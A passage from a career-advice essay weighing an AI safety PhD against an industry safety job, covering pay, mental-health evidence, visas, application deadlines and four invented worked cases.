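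| $150,000 throughout | $58,460 at Stanford | 5 years | $458,000 |
| £85,000 at the AI Security Institute | £23,805 in London | 4 years | £245,000 |

These sums leave out pay rises, equity, pensions and the student's internship earnings. Tax narrows the gap, especially in Britain, where income tax and national insurance would reduce the £245,000 to about £144,000.

Few people finishing a first degree could get the job in the top row, because Anthropic asks for significant engineering experience. For most of them, the second or third row is a better guide.

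A graduate who gave up $1.28 million would have to earn an extra $43,000 or so a year for thirty years to get it back, even ignoring interest. A PhD might not raise pay by that much, since several safety teams now hire people with and without one into much the same role. People who choose a career for its effect on AI risk may not mind earning less, but savings would let them take a low-paid job later or spend six months on an idea that nobody will fund.

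### Going back to a stipend

Gleave and colleagues point out that how a stipend feels depends on what the student lived on before. A new graduate who has lived like a student will feel richer, but someone coming from an industry job will feel they have taken a massive pay cut, even though they may have savings and live better than the other students.

The drop in pay complicates the advice to work for a year or two and then start a PhD. Someone on $150,000 who rents a larger flat and gets used to eating out has to give these up to live on $58,460, a 61% cut. That gets harder the longer they stay in the job, so they may end up not doing a PhD without ever deciding against it. Gleave and colleagues suggest that people who plan to return keep to a fairly strict budget while working, so that their spending doesn't rise with their salary.

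### What surveys of students can show

Reports of a mental health crisis among PhD students come mostly from surveys. The largest summary is a 2021 meta-analysis by Satinsky and colleagues. *The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2024) describes it as covering 16 surveys and more than 23,000 PhD students. About 24% reported symptoms of depression and 17% symptoms of anxiety. In surveys of economics PhD students, about 25% of 513 students at eight leading American departments and almost 35% of 556 students at 14 European departments reported moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety.

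Students choose whether to answer such surveys, and those who are struggling may be more or less likely to respond. The questionnaires also tend to produce higher rates of depression than clinical interviews. Even a representative survey at a single point in time couldn't show that PhDs make people ill, because people already prone to depression might be more likely to enrol.

### Following the same people before and during a PhD

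Two Swedish studies avoid most of these problems by using national health records, which cover nearly everyone and go back to before the students enrolled. Bergvall and colleagues followed 20,085 people who started a PhD between 2006 and 2017. They compared these students with master's graduates of the same sex, age and field who graduated at about the same time but never started a PhD.

Before the PhD, both groups collected prescriptions for antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs and sleeping pills at similar rates. The students' rate then rose faster. By the fifth year, the chance that a student collected such medication in a given year was 2.5 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, or one extra student in forty. That increase equals 39.5% of the rate just before the PhD. The rate fell after the fifth year, when many students finish, but was still somewhat raised seven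 to ten years after the start. *The impact of PhD studies on mental health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2025), the published version, also reports a 40% rise.

Greater willingness to see a doctor probably doesn't explain the rise in medication use, because prescriptions for most other kinds of drug rose much less and hospital admissions for mental disorders rose too. The stress of leaving university and starting something new doesn't explain it either, because finishing a master's degree had no such effect on people who didn't go on to a PhD. For comparison, the sudden death of a parent raised use of the same medication by 28%, or 3 percentage points, and the effect was gone by the second year. The PhD effect was slightly smaller in percentage points but lasted much longer.

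*PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024) used a smaller sample of 3,407 Swedish-born students who started between 2009 and 2011. In a given year, 6.7% of them were diagnosed with or treated for depression, compared with 5.6% of master's graduates who hadn't gone on to a PhD. The two groups had followed similar paths before the PhD, and the gap attributable to the PhD reached 2.4 percentage points by the fifth year. These results support the other study, but the two aren't independent because they share some records.

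Medical records miss people who never seek help, so they can't be compared directly with surveys. Keloharju and colleagues adjusted for this and estimated that about 10.4% of the students had clinically significant depression, less than half the rate in the meta-analysis. They also found no sign that more competitive programmes did more harm.

These studies are good evidence that PhDs worsen some students' mental health in Sweden. The effect could be larger in the United States, where students often face exams and heavy coursework in the early years. Swedish PhD students are university employees with paid parental leave and the right to change supervisor if a conflict arises. The studies compare PhDs with the jobs that master's graduates in general take, not with jobs in alignment research.

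Bergvall and colleagues studied PhD students who took no psychiatric medication in the year before they enrolled. Those who had taken it earlier were 2.84 times as likely to start again during the PhD as those who had never been prescribed it, and women were 1.67 times as likely to start as men. Both groups would probably have had higher rates in other jobs too, so these ratios don't show that the PhD harmed them more. Still, someone with a history of depression has reason to arrange support before starting a PhD.

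### Whether other research jobs are easier

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes how a student with little help can go months without good news, or lose months of work because someone else published the same result. The author became unhappy and unproductive, and quit. The author had decided before starting to try the PhD and then reconsider, which helped.

Gleave and colleagues accept that many PhD students suffer, often with limited support, but think much of the suffering comes from open-ended research itself, which is hard to learn even in a good programme. From what they have seen, independent researchers and staff at some alignment non-profits may be doing just as badly. They also say that people are often happier in more structured roles and at well-managed organisations, and that anyone at high risk should seriously consider these.

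If the strain of a PhD comes largely from the uncertainty of research, someone who leaves to do independent research may get no relief, and will lose the stipend and the supervisor. A research engineer with a clear task and a team avoids much of the strain but gets less practice at choosing questions, because working through uncertainty helps students learn to judge ideas. Isolation and bad supervision also cause strain, but they don't have this benefit.

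Nobody seems to have published data on the mental health of staff at safety organisations, so this reply rests on anecdote. The nearest evidence comes from Sweden, where PhD students employed by companies were 28% less likely to start psychiatric medication than those employed by universities. Bergvall and colleagues suggest that worry about academic careers may explain some of the difference, but companies may also hire students who were already less likely to become ill. These students were still doing PhDs, so the finding is weak evidence about ordinary safety jobs, where fear of an AI catastrophe or long hours before a model's release could also cause strain.

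### How a PhD can help a foreign researcher stay

A funded PhD can give a foreigner several years of legal residence, an income and a way into the local job market. A commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a forum post from late 2024, wrote that American higher education is one of the easiest ways for junior people to get long-term permission to work in the US, and far cheaper than most other ways if someone else pays. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* also acknowledges that visa problems can rule out other jobs and make a stable PhD more attractive.

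Anthropic sponsors visas, though it says it can't do so for every role or candidate. The AI Security Institute may be able to hire people of any nationality, but strongly prefers those eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires about three years' residence in Britain. A foreign student would typically meet that residence requirement by the end of a British PhD.

In the United States, foreign PhD students usually hold an F-1 visa. Under the rules in force in 2025, graduates in science and engineering could work for up to three years after the degree without a separate work visa, through one year of optional practical training and a two-year extension. During that time an employer could enter them in the annual lottery for an H-1B work visa. Universities and non-profit research organisations could sponsor people for an H-1B outside the lottery.

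A presidential proclamation in September 2025 added a $100,000 payment to many new H-1B applications. Under official guidance issued the next month, the payment generally didn't apply to people already in the United States who were changing status, such as recent graduates. This exemption made an American degree more valuable to foreigners. The proclamation was due to expire after a year unless the president extended it. The government had also proposed admitting students for at most four years at a time, so many PhD students would have to apply to extend their stay before finishing. Applicants need to check which of these rules now apply.

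Britain gives PhD graduates a clearer advantage. Its Graduate visa lets them stay for three years and take almost any job without a sponsor. The government decided in 2025 to keep this period for PhDs but cut it to 18 months for most other graduates who apply from January 2027. When the visa expires, a researcher usually needs an employer to sponsor a Skilled Worker visa.

Advice to quit an unhappy PhD tends to overlook immigration status. A foreign student's right to remain in the country normally depends on being enrolled, so they can't take as long as a citizen to find another job after leaving. They therefore have more to lose from a bad supervisor, and more reason to question a lab's current students before accepting an offer.

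### Doctoral funding in 2026

A PhD offers this security only if it is funded. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* advises against doing a PhD without funding. Funded places have become harder to get in the United States, where major research universities are admitting fewer doctoral students. In Britain, UKRI limits the share of its studentships in each cohort that can go to international students, and the limit varies between its research councils. Foreign applicants there may need a scholarship from their own government or a university.

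Funded students' pay may not keep up with prices. In May 2026 MIT announced a 3% stipend rise for students on fellowships. The students' union, MIT GSU, was negotiating with the university over pay, and its *MIT can afford to give grad workers a living wage* compares the rise with inflation of 4.2% and a 3.5% increase in the university's graduate rents. Pay for research and teaching assistants was still under negotiation that month, according to MIT's *AY2027 Stipend Levels*.

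UKRI raised its minimum stipend by 8% before inflation in 2025, but a critic quoted in Chemistry World said the new level was still almost £1,000 below its real value 22 years earlier. The 2026 rise of £1,025 would close that gap only if prices had not risen in the meantime. Only about 21% of students get more than the minimum, so most British applicants should budget on the minimum.

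## Weighing the options in four cases

People choose between the specific offers they have, not between the average PhD and the average safety job. Gleave and colleagues recommend exploring more than one route at once, because the best option on one route is usually much better than the median option on another. Someone who follows this advice may have to hold a PhD offer while looking for a job, or leave a PhD when a better job appears.

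### The option value of applying

The 2024 forum post *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* argues that junior safety researchers without firm plans should apply even if they doubt they want a PhD. Most American programmes take applications only once a year, so someone who skips the December 2026 round can't normally start until autumn 2028. Applying has option value because someone who gets an offer can wait months before deciding, and by then may have found a safety job or changed their mind about research.

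The post's author applied for PhDs after a safety research programme and about a year of technical safety work, without knowing whether a PhD was a good idea. The author received a few good offers and grew keener on the PhD over the year, but still might not start it. Before the current dispute, *Why you should consider applying for grad school* (80,000 Hours, 2017) urged readers to apply that year because many of the people the organisation had coached seemed too reluctant.

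The post estimates that applying takes a few days of full-time work, or a few weeks for careful applications to many places, plus fees of about $80 per application. But *Reflections of a Pinoy applying to CS PhD programs abroad* (ljvmiranda921, 2025) reports fees of $1,350 to $1,500 for seven applications, or about $200 each, after the applicant missed some fee-waiver deadlines.

Suppose an applicant spends two weeks on applications, has a 30% chance of an offer from a good programme, and would then have a 30% chance of preferring it to every other option. The applications have a 9% chance of changing what the applicant does, so they are worth the time if a preferred PhD offer is better than the next-best option by the equivalent of at least 22 weeks of work. That is a small advantage to require of a five-year degree. For someone with a 2% chance of an offer, the required advantage is more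 than six years of work, and the two weeks would be better spent on a research project that could strengthen a later application.

Admission is therefore the main limit on the argument. A commenter said that Britain's AI doctoral training centres accept about 10% of applicants. If seven applications each had an independent 10% chance, the applicant would have a 52% chance of at least one offer. But every application relies on the same grades, publications and referees, so an applicant rejected by one programme is more likely to be rejected by the others.

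### How and when to apply

In early October 2026, applicants for autumn 2027 have about eight weeks left to apply. The University of Oxford's *DPhil in Computer Science* page lists a deadline of midday on 2 December for a course that starts on 10 October 2027 and takes three to four years. The University of Maryland's *Applying for Admission* page lists 4 December. Some British programmes also accept spring applications from people who have their own funding.

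Letters of recommendation take the longest because other people have to write them. The forum post advises asking three people immediately, lining up substitutes, and first filling in each form up to the request for references, so that referees have as much time as possible. Maryland gives referees two weeks after the applicant's deadline. A commenter who had received several late requests that week said these are normal, and suggested sending the referee notes on specific pieces of work or offering a rough draft to edit.

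Another reader thought it was already too late to apply, with two weeks left before the deadline. A chatbot had told this reader that a single application would take 43 to 59 hours over four to six weeks. Someone else, who had applied to machine-learning PhDs in two weeks and received an offer, called such estimates wildly high. A late start is much harder for applicants who have never done research with someone who could write them a strong recommendation letter.

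Applications after the first take less work because the applicant can adapt the same statement of purpose, so one commenter recommended sending many. A chemist disagreed. The chemist had tailored each application and done fairly well, while better-qualified acquaintances who spent less time on each one had more rejections. An applicant can follow both pieces of advice by writing one good general statement, then spending the extra hours tailoring it for the few supervisors who matter most. A commenter on *How to apply for a PhD* also suggests reading successful applicants' statements for their style and level of detail, and asking current PhD students for comments.

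### Accepting an offer and changing your mind

American universities usually ask for an answer by 15 April. Under the Council of Graduate Schools' *April 15 Resolution* (2026), which many of them have signed, students don't have to accept or decline a funded offer for the autumn before that date. A student who has accepted can still withdraw by telling the programme in writing and, according to the Council's *April 15 Resolution FAQ*, doesn't need a formal release from that programme before accepting another offer.

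The protection doesn't cover offers of admission without funding, or offers from universities that haven't signed. A programme may also require applicants to say by an earlier date whether they have decided, and may withdraw funding from those who don't respond. Some universities describe stricter rules. Under a sample offer letter in the University of Minnesota's *Admissions Policies Guidelines*, students need a release after 15 April before they can accept another programme's offer. Applicants should check their own offer letters, because the rules vary.

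The resolution allows an applicant to withdraw in August, but doing so can leave a supervisor without a student for the year. The forum post recommends warning the supervisor of this possibility once an offer arrives. This may lose the applicant some goodwill, but a supervisor who reacts badly to doubts in April would probably react worse if the student quit two years later.

### Leaving after enrolling

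A student can also leave. Those in MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department may leave with a master's degree, since all PhD students there earn one on the way, according to the department's *Admission Process*. Some students take leave instead of resigning. In *I dropped out of my PhD*, samzliu describes taking leave to start a company, with no plan to return, though returning was possible in theory.

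Starting again is harder. *Should you do a PhD* warns that most people get only one PhD, since some universities reject applicants who already have one, and someone who dropped out may struggle to get a second chance (the author is very unsure about this). Delaying a first PhD usually does much less harm than starting one and dropping out. So someone who joins a poor programme because they can always leave may lose their chance at a good one.

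The forum post acknowledges that leaving may upset the supervisor and harm the safety community. A professor who loses a student to an AI company might well hesitate to take another applicant with the same interests. The student may also need that professor's recommendation letter.

Students also find it hard to leave. According to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, many who should quit stay because they feel they would be failing, letting people down or taking a huge risk. The option to leave does little for a student who will never use it. Students who plan, as the post's author did, to review the decision could write down a date and conditions in advance, such as having tested at least one idea of their own by the end of the second year.

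### Four invented cases

The four people below and their numbers are invented. As before, f is the value of a PhD year relative to a year in a safety job, D is the number of years until graduation, and H is the half-life in years. The calculations use a half-life of six years, which roughly matches Metaculus's median date of October 2032 for its harder AGI question. The table also gives results for half-lives of three and fifteen years.

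| Case | f | D | Multiplier if H = 3 | Multiplier if H = 6 | Multiplier if H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate with two strong offers | 0.6 | 5 | 1.87 | 1.31 | 1.10 |
| Former fellow with no job | 0.5 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Student with a grant-funded place | 0.1 | 4 | 1.44 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| Second-year student with a job offer | 0.7 | 3 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.04 |

Where the break-even multiplier is below 1, the PhD comes out ahead even if it doesn't improve the person's later work at all.

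### A graduate with two strong offers

Asha is finishing a master's degree. She has been offered a job on a strong safety team and a PhD place at a leading American programme, with a supervisor who works on alignment. She could do alignment research from the start of the PhD, but courses would take up part of the first two years, so f is 0.6. With D = 5 and H = 6, she has a 56% chance of graduating before advanced AI arrives, and the multiplier is (1 − 0.6 × 0.44) / 0.56 = 1.31.

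Asha's work after a PhD has to be 31% better than it would be after five years on a strong team, which is a demanding standard. If she wants to be a research engineer, she should take the job, since even Gleave and colleagues think a great team teaches execution faster than a PhD does. If she wants to lead research, the choice depends on whether the team would let her test her own ideas in the first couple of years. Such a team would offer much of what makes a PhD valuable, and no evidence shows that the PhD would make her work another 31% better.

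The PhD becomes the better choice if the team's managers choose every project. Asha could then spend five years getting very good at carrying out other people's plans, while the PhD would give her practice at making her own. If she also expects AI to take longer, with a half-life of fifteen years, the PhD needs to improve her work by only 10% to be worth it. She could also ask the university to hold her place for a year. If it agrees, she can find out how the team works before giving up the PhD.

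### A former fellow with a PhD offer and no job

Ben has finished a fellowship and applied for safety jobs without success. He has a funded PhD place at a decent university, where his supervisor knows little about alignment but would let him work on it. In his case, f = 0.5, D = 5 and H = 6. If he also had a job offer, the multiplier would be 1.39.

Without one, he has to compare the PhD with a search. Suppose he has a 30% chance of finding a safety job in any year, and fills each year of searching with independent research worth a fifth of a year in a job. Let V be the value of searching, where starting a job today is worth 1. The chance that advanced AI hasn't arrived after a year is 0.89, so:

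V = 0.2 × 0.11 + 0.89 × (0.3 + 0.7V)

The first term is the year of searching. The second covers what follows if AI hasn't arrived, which is either a job or another year of searching. Solving the equation gives V = 0.77, and the multiplier falls to (0.77 − 0.5 × 0.44) / 0.56 = 0.98. It would be 1.15 if his chance of getting a job each year were 60%, and 0.61 if it were 10%.

These figures favour the PhD because they assume that Ben gets a safety job as soon as he graduates. If he then faced the same search as today, the multiplier would be 1.27. But he can keep applying for jobs during the PhD, and a PhD year is worth more to alignment than a year of searching, so he should enrol. He should tell the supervisor that he is still interested in safety jobs, and leave if a much better offer comes. He can also keep looking in the months between accepting the place and starting it.

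Another fellowship would be a less reliable fallback. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* puts Pivotal's acceptance rate at about 3%, and Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Applying still makes sense, since Pivotal's main form takes most people less than an hour.

Independent research suits a few people better than a PhD. Gleave and colleagues would ask Ben whether he already has most of the skills his project needs, has a research record, has done well with little supervision before, and knows who would mentor him and for how long. A commenter under Lawsen's post who chose independent research, partly because of PhD pay, said that learning rigour without a PhD took much more initiative and that the lack of prestige might hinder some plans. The commenter still thought being able to learn only the skills alignment needs was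 worth these drawbacks.

The answer would change if the supervisor expected Ben to work on something else. If f were 0.1, the PhD years would be worth less to alignment than his independent research, and the multiplier would rise to 1.29. He might then do better to keep searching and apply again in December.

### A place on someone else's grant

Chloe has a master's degree and two offers, neither in alignment. A European professor would employ her for four years on a grant to improve traffic forecasting. A software company would hire her as a machine-learning engineer. She hopes to move into safety afterwards.

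She expects to do a little alignment work in her spare time during the PhD, so f = 0.1, with D = 4 and H = 6. Suppose that if she took the engineering job, she would do no alignment work for two years and then join a safety organisation. That path is worth 0.79 times as much as starting safety work today, because 0.79 is the chance that advanced AI takes longer than two years. The multiplier is (0.79 − 0.1 × 0.37) / 0.63 = 1.20.

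A 20% improvement might be plausible for a student who spent four years choosing and testing ideas, but Chloe would spend them on a question the professor chose before she arrived. This lack of freedom makes the engineering job the better choice. The job would at least teach her to build and debug large systems, a skill safety teams need. A commenter on *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* also recommends ordinary work for a while because it helps people tell a real interest in research from reluctance to leave university. Chloe could still do a first PhD later if she got a better offer.

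A different agreement with the professor could reverse this. If Chloe could spend two days a week on alignment from the beginning, f might rise to 0.4, and the multiplier would fall to 1.02. She should get the agreement in writing and check that the grant allows it. The engineering job also loses its advantage if she would need four years to move from the company into safety, because the multiplier then falls to 0.94. Before accepting the job, she should find out whether the company's engineers publish anything or have moved to safety teams.

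### A job offer in the second year

Daniel is near the end of his second year in a five-year American PhD on alignment, and a company safety team wants him to start in the summer. Whichever he chooses, he can't get back the two years he has spent and he keeps what he learned, so D is 3, the number of years left. He has finished his courses and now does research full-time, so f is 0.7. With H = 6, the multiplier is (1 − 0.7 × 0.29) / 0.71 = 1.12. Counting all five years would give 1.23 and make staying look worse than it is.

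The 12% has to come from the remaining three years. Those may be the best years of the degree, because Gleave and colleagues advise students to start on other people's projects and move to their own after the first year or two. Daniel has finished that first stage but has had little time to pursue his own agenda. The team, however, could give him colleagues who study newer models and see how those models fail.

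The two routes are so close that the choice depends mostly on whether he can return to the PhD. If the university will give him a year's leave, he should take the job and use the year to find out whether the team lets him develop his ideas. He should first finish any paper that others depend on and discuss the move with his supervisor, whose recommendation he may need again. If he is a foreign student, he also has to check that taking leave won't end his right to stay in the country.

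If the university refuses leave, and Daniel has a promising agenda and a good supervisor, he has more reason to finish. The company might take him as an intern in the meantime and hire him later. Shorter timelines would give him more reason to leave, since with a half-life of three years the PhD has to improve his work by 30% to be worth finishing. A bad second year would too. If he is unproductive and no longer believes in his project, f is well below 0.7, and feeling that quitting is a failure is a poor reason to stay.

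### What to find out before accepting

In these cases, f depends heavily on one supervisor or manager. Applicants can learn a good deal about that person in advance, mostly from people who already work with them.

Gleave and colleagues tell applicants to ask how good a researcher the supervisor is, how good a mentor, how interested in AI safety, and how much freedom students have to choose their own projects. The supervisor's papers from the past few years are the best evidence of research skill, provided the applicant checks whether the supervisor or a former student had the main idea. To judge mentoring, applicants can ask current students when they last met the supervisor alone and what changed in their project as a result. A commenter with a PhD in cognitive psychology has seen stress and poor mentoring seriously harm many students, and thinks nobody should start a PhD in any subject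 without a very good idea of how their adviser treats students.

Applicants can also ask the supervisor's students what happened the last time one of them proposed something the supervisor disliked. If nobody remembers such a case, students may have less freedom than the supervisor claims. It also helps to ask about students who left early, and to talk to one if possible, because an applicant who may want to leave needs to know how the supervisor reacts to departures.

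A supervisor's interest in safety is the easiest of these qualities to replace, since a student can get advice about relevance from researchers elsewhere. A supervisor who is indifferent to alignment but mentors well and tolerates students' projects is a better choice than an enthusiast who never has time. *How to apply for a PhD* likewise argues that a good relationship with the adviser matters more than prestige.

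A job applicant should ask the prospective manager how much time each week goes to discussing research with new staff rather than checking their progress. The manager should also be able to name a recent newcomer who tested their own idea, and say how long that person had worked there and how much time and computing power they got. A policy of free time is weaker evidence than such an example. Junior team members can confirm whether people use free time for their own ideas or spend it on deadlines.

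An applicant can ask about research that outsiders haven't seen, including what share of last year's finished projects was published, how long approval took, who can stop a paper, and whether staff may discuss unpublished ideas with academics. The manager may be unable to describe a blocked result, but can usually say whether any were blocked and what kind of reason the company gave. Anyone who might want a PhD later should also ask whether junior staff are listed as authors, because a university will want to see papers and a letter from someone who knows the applicant's research well.
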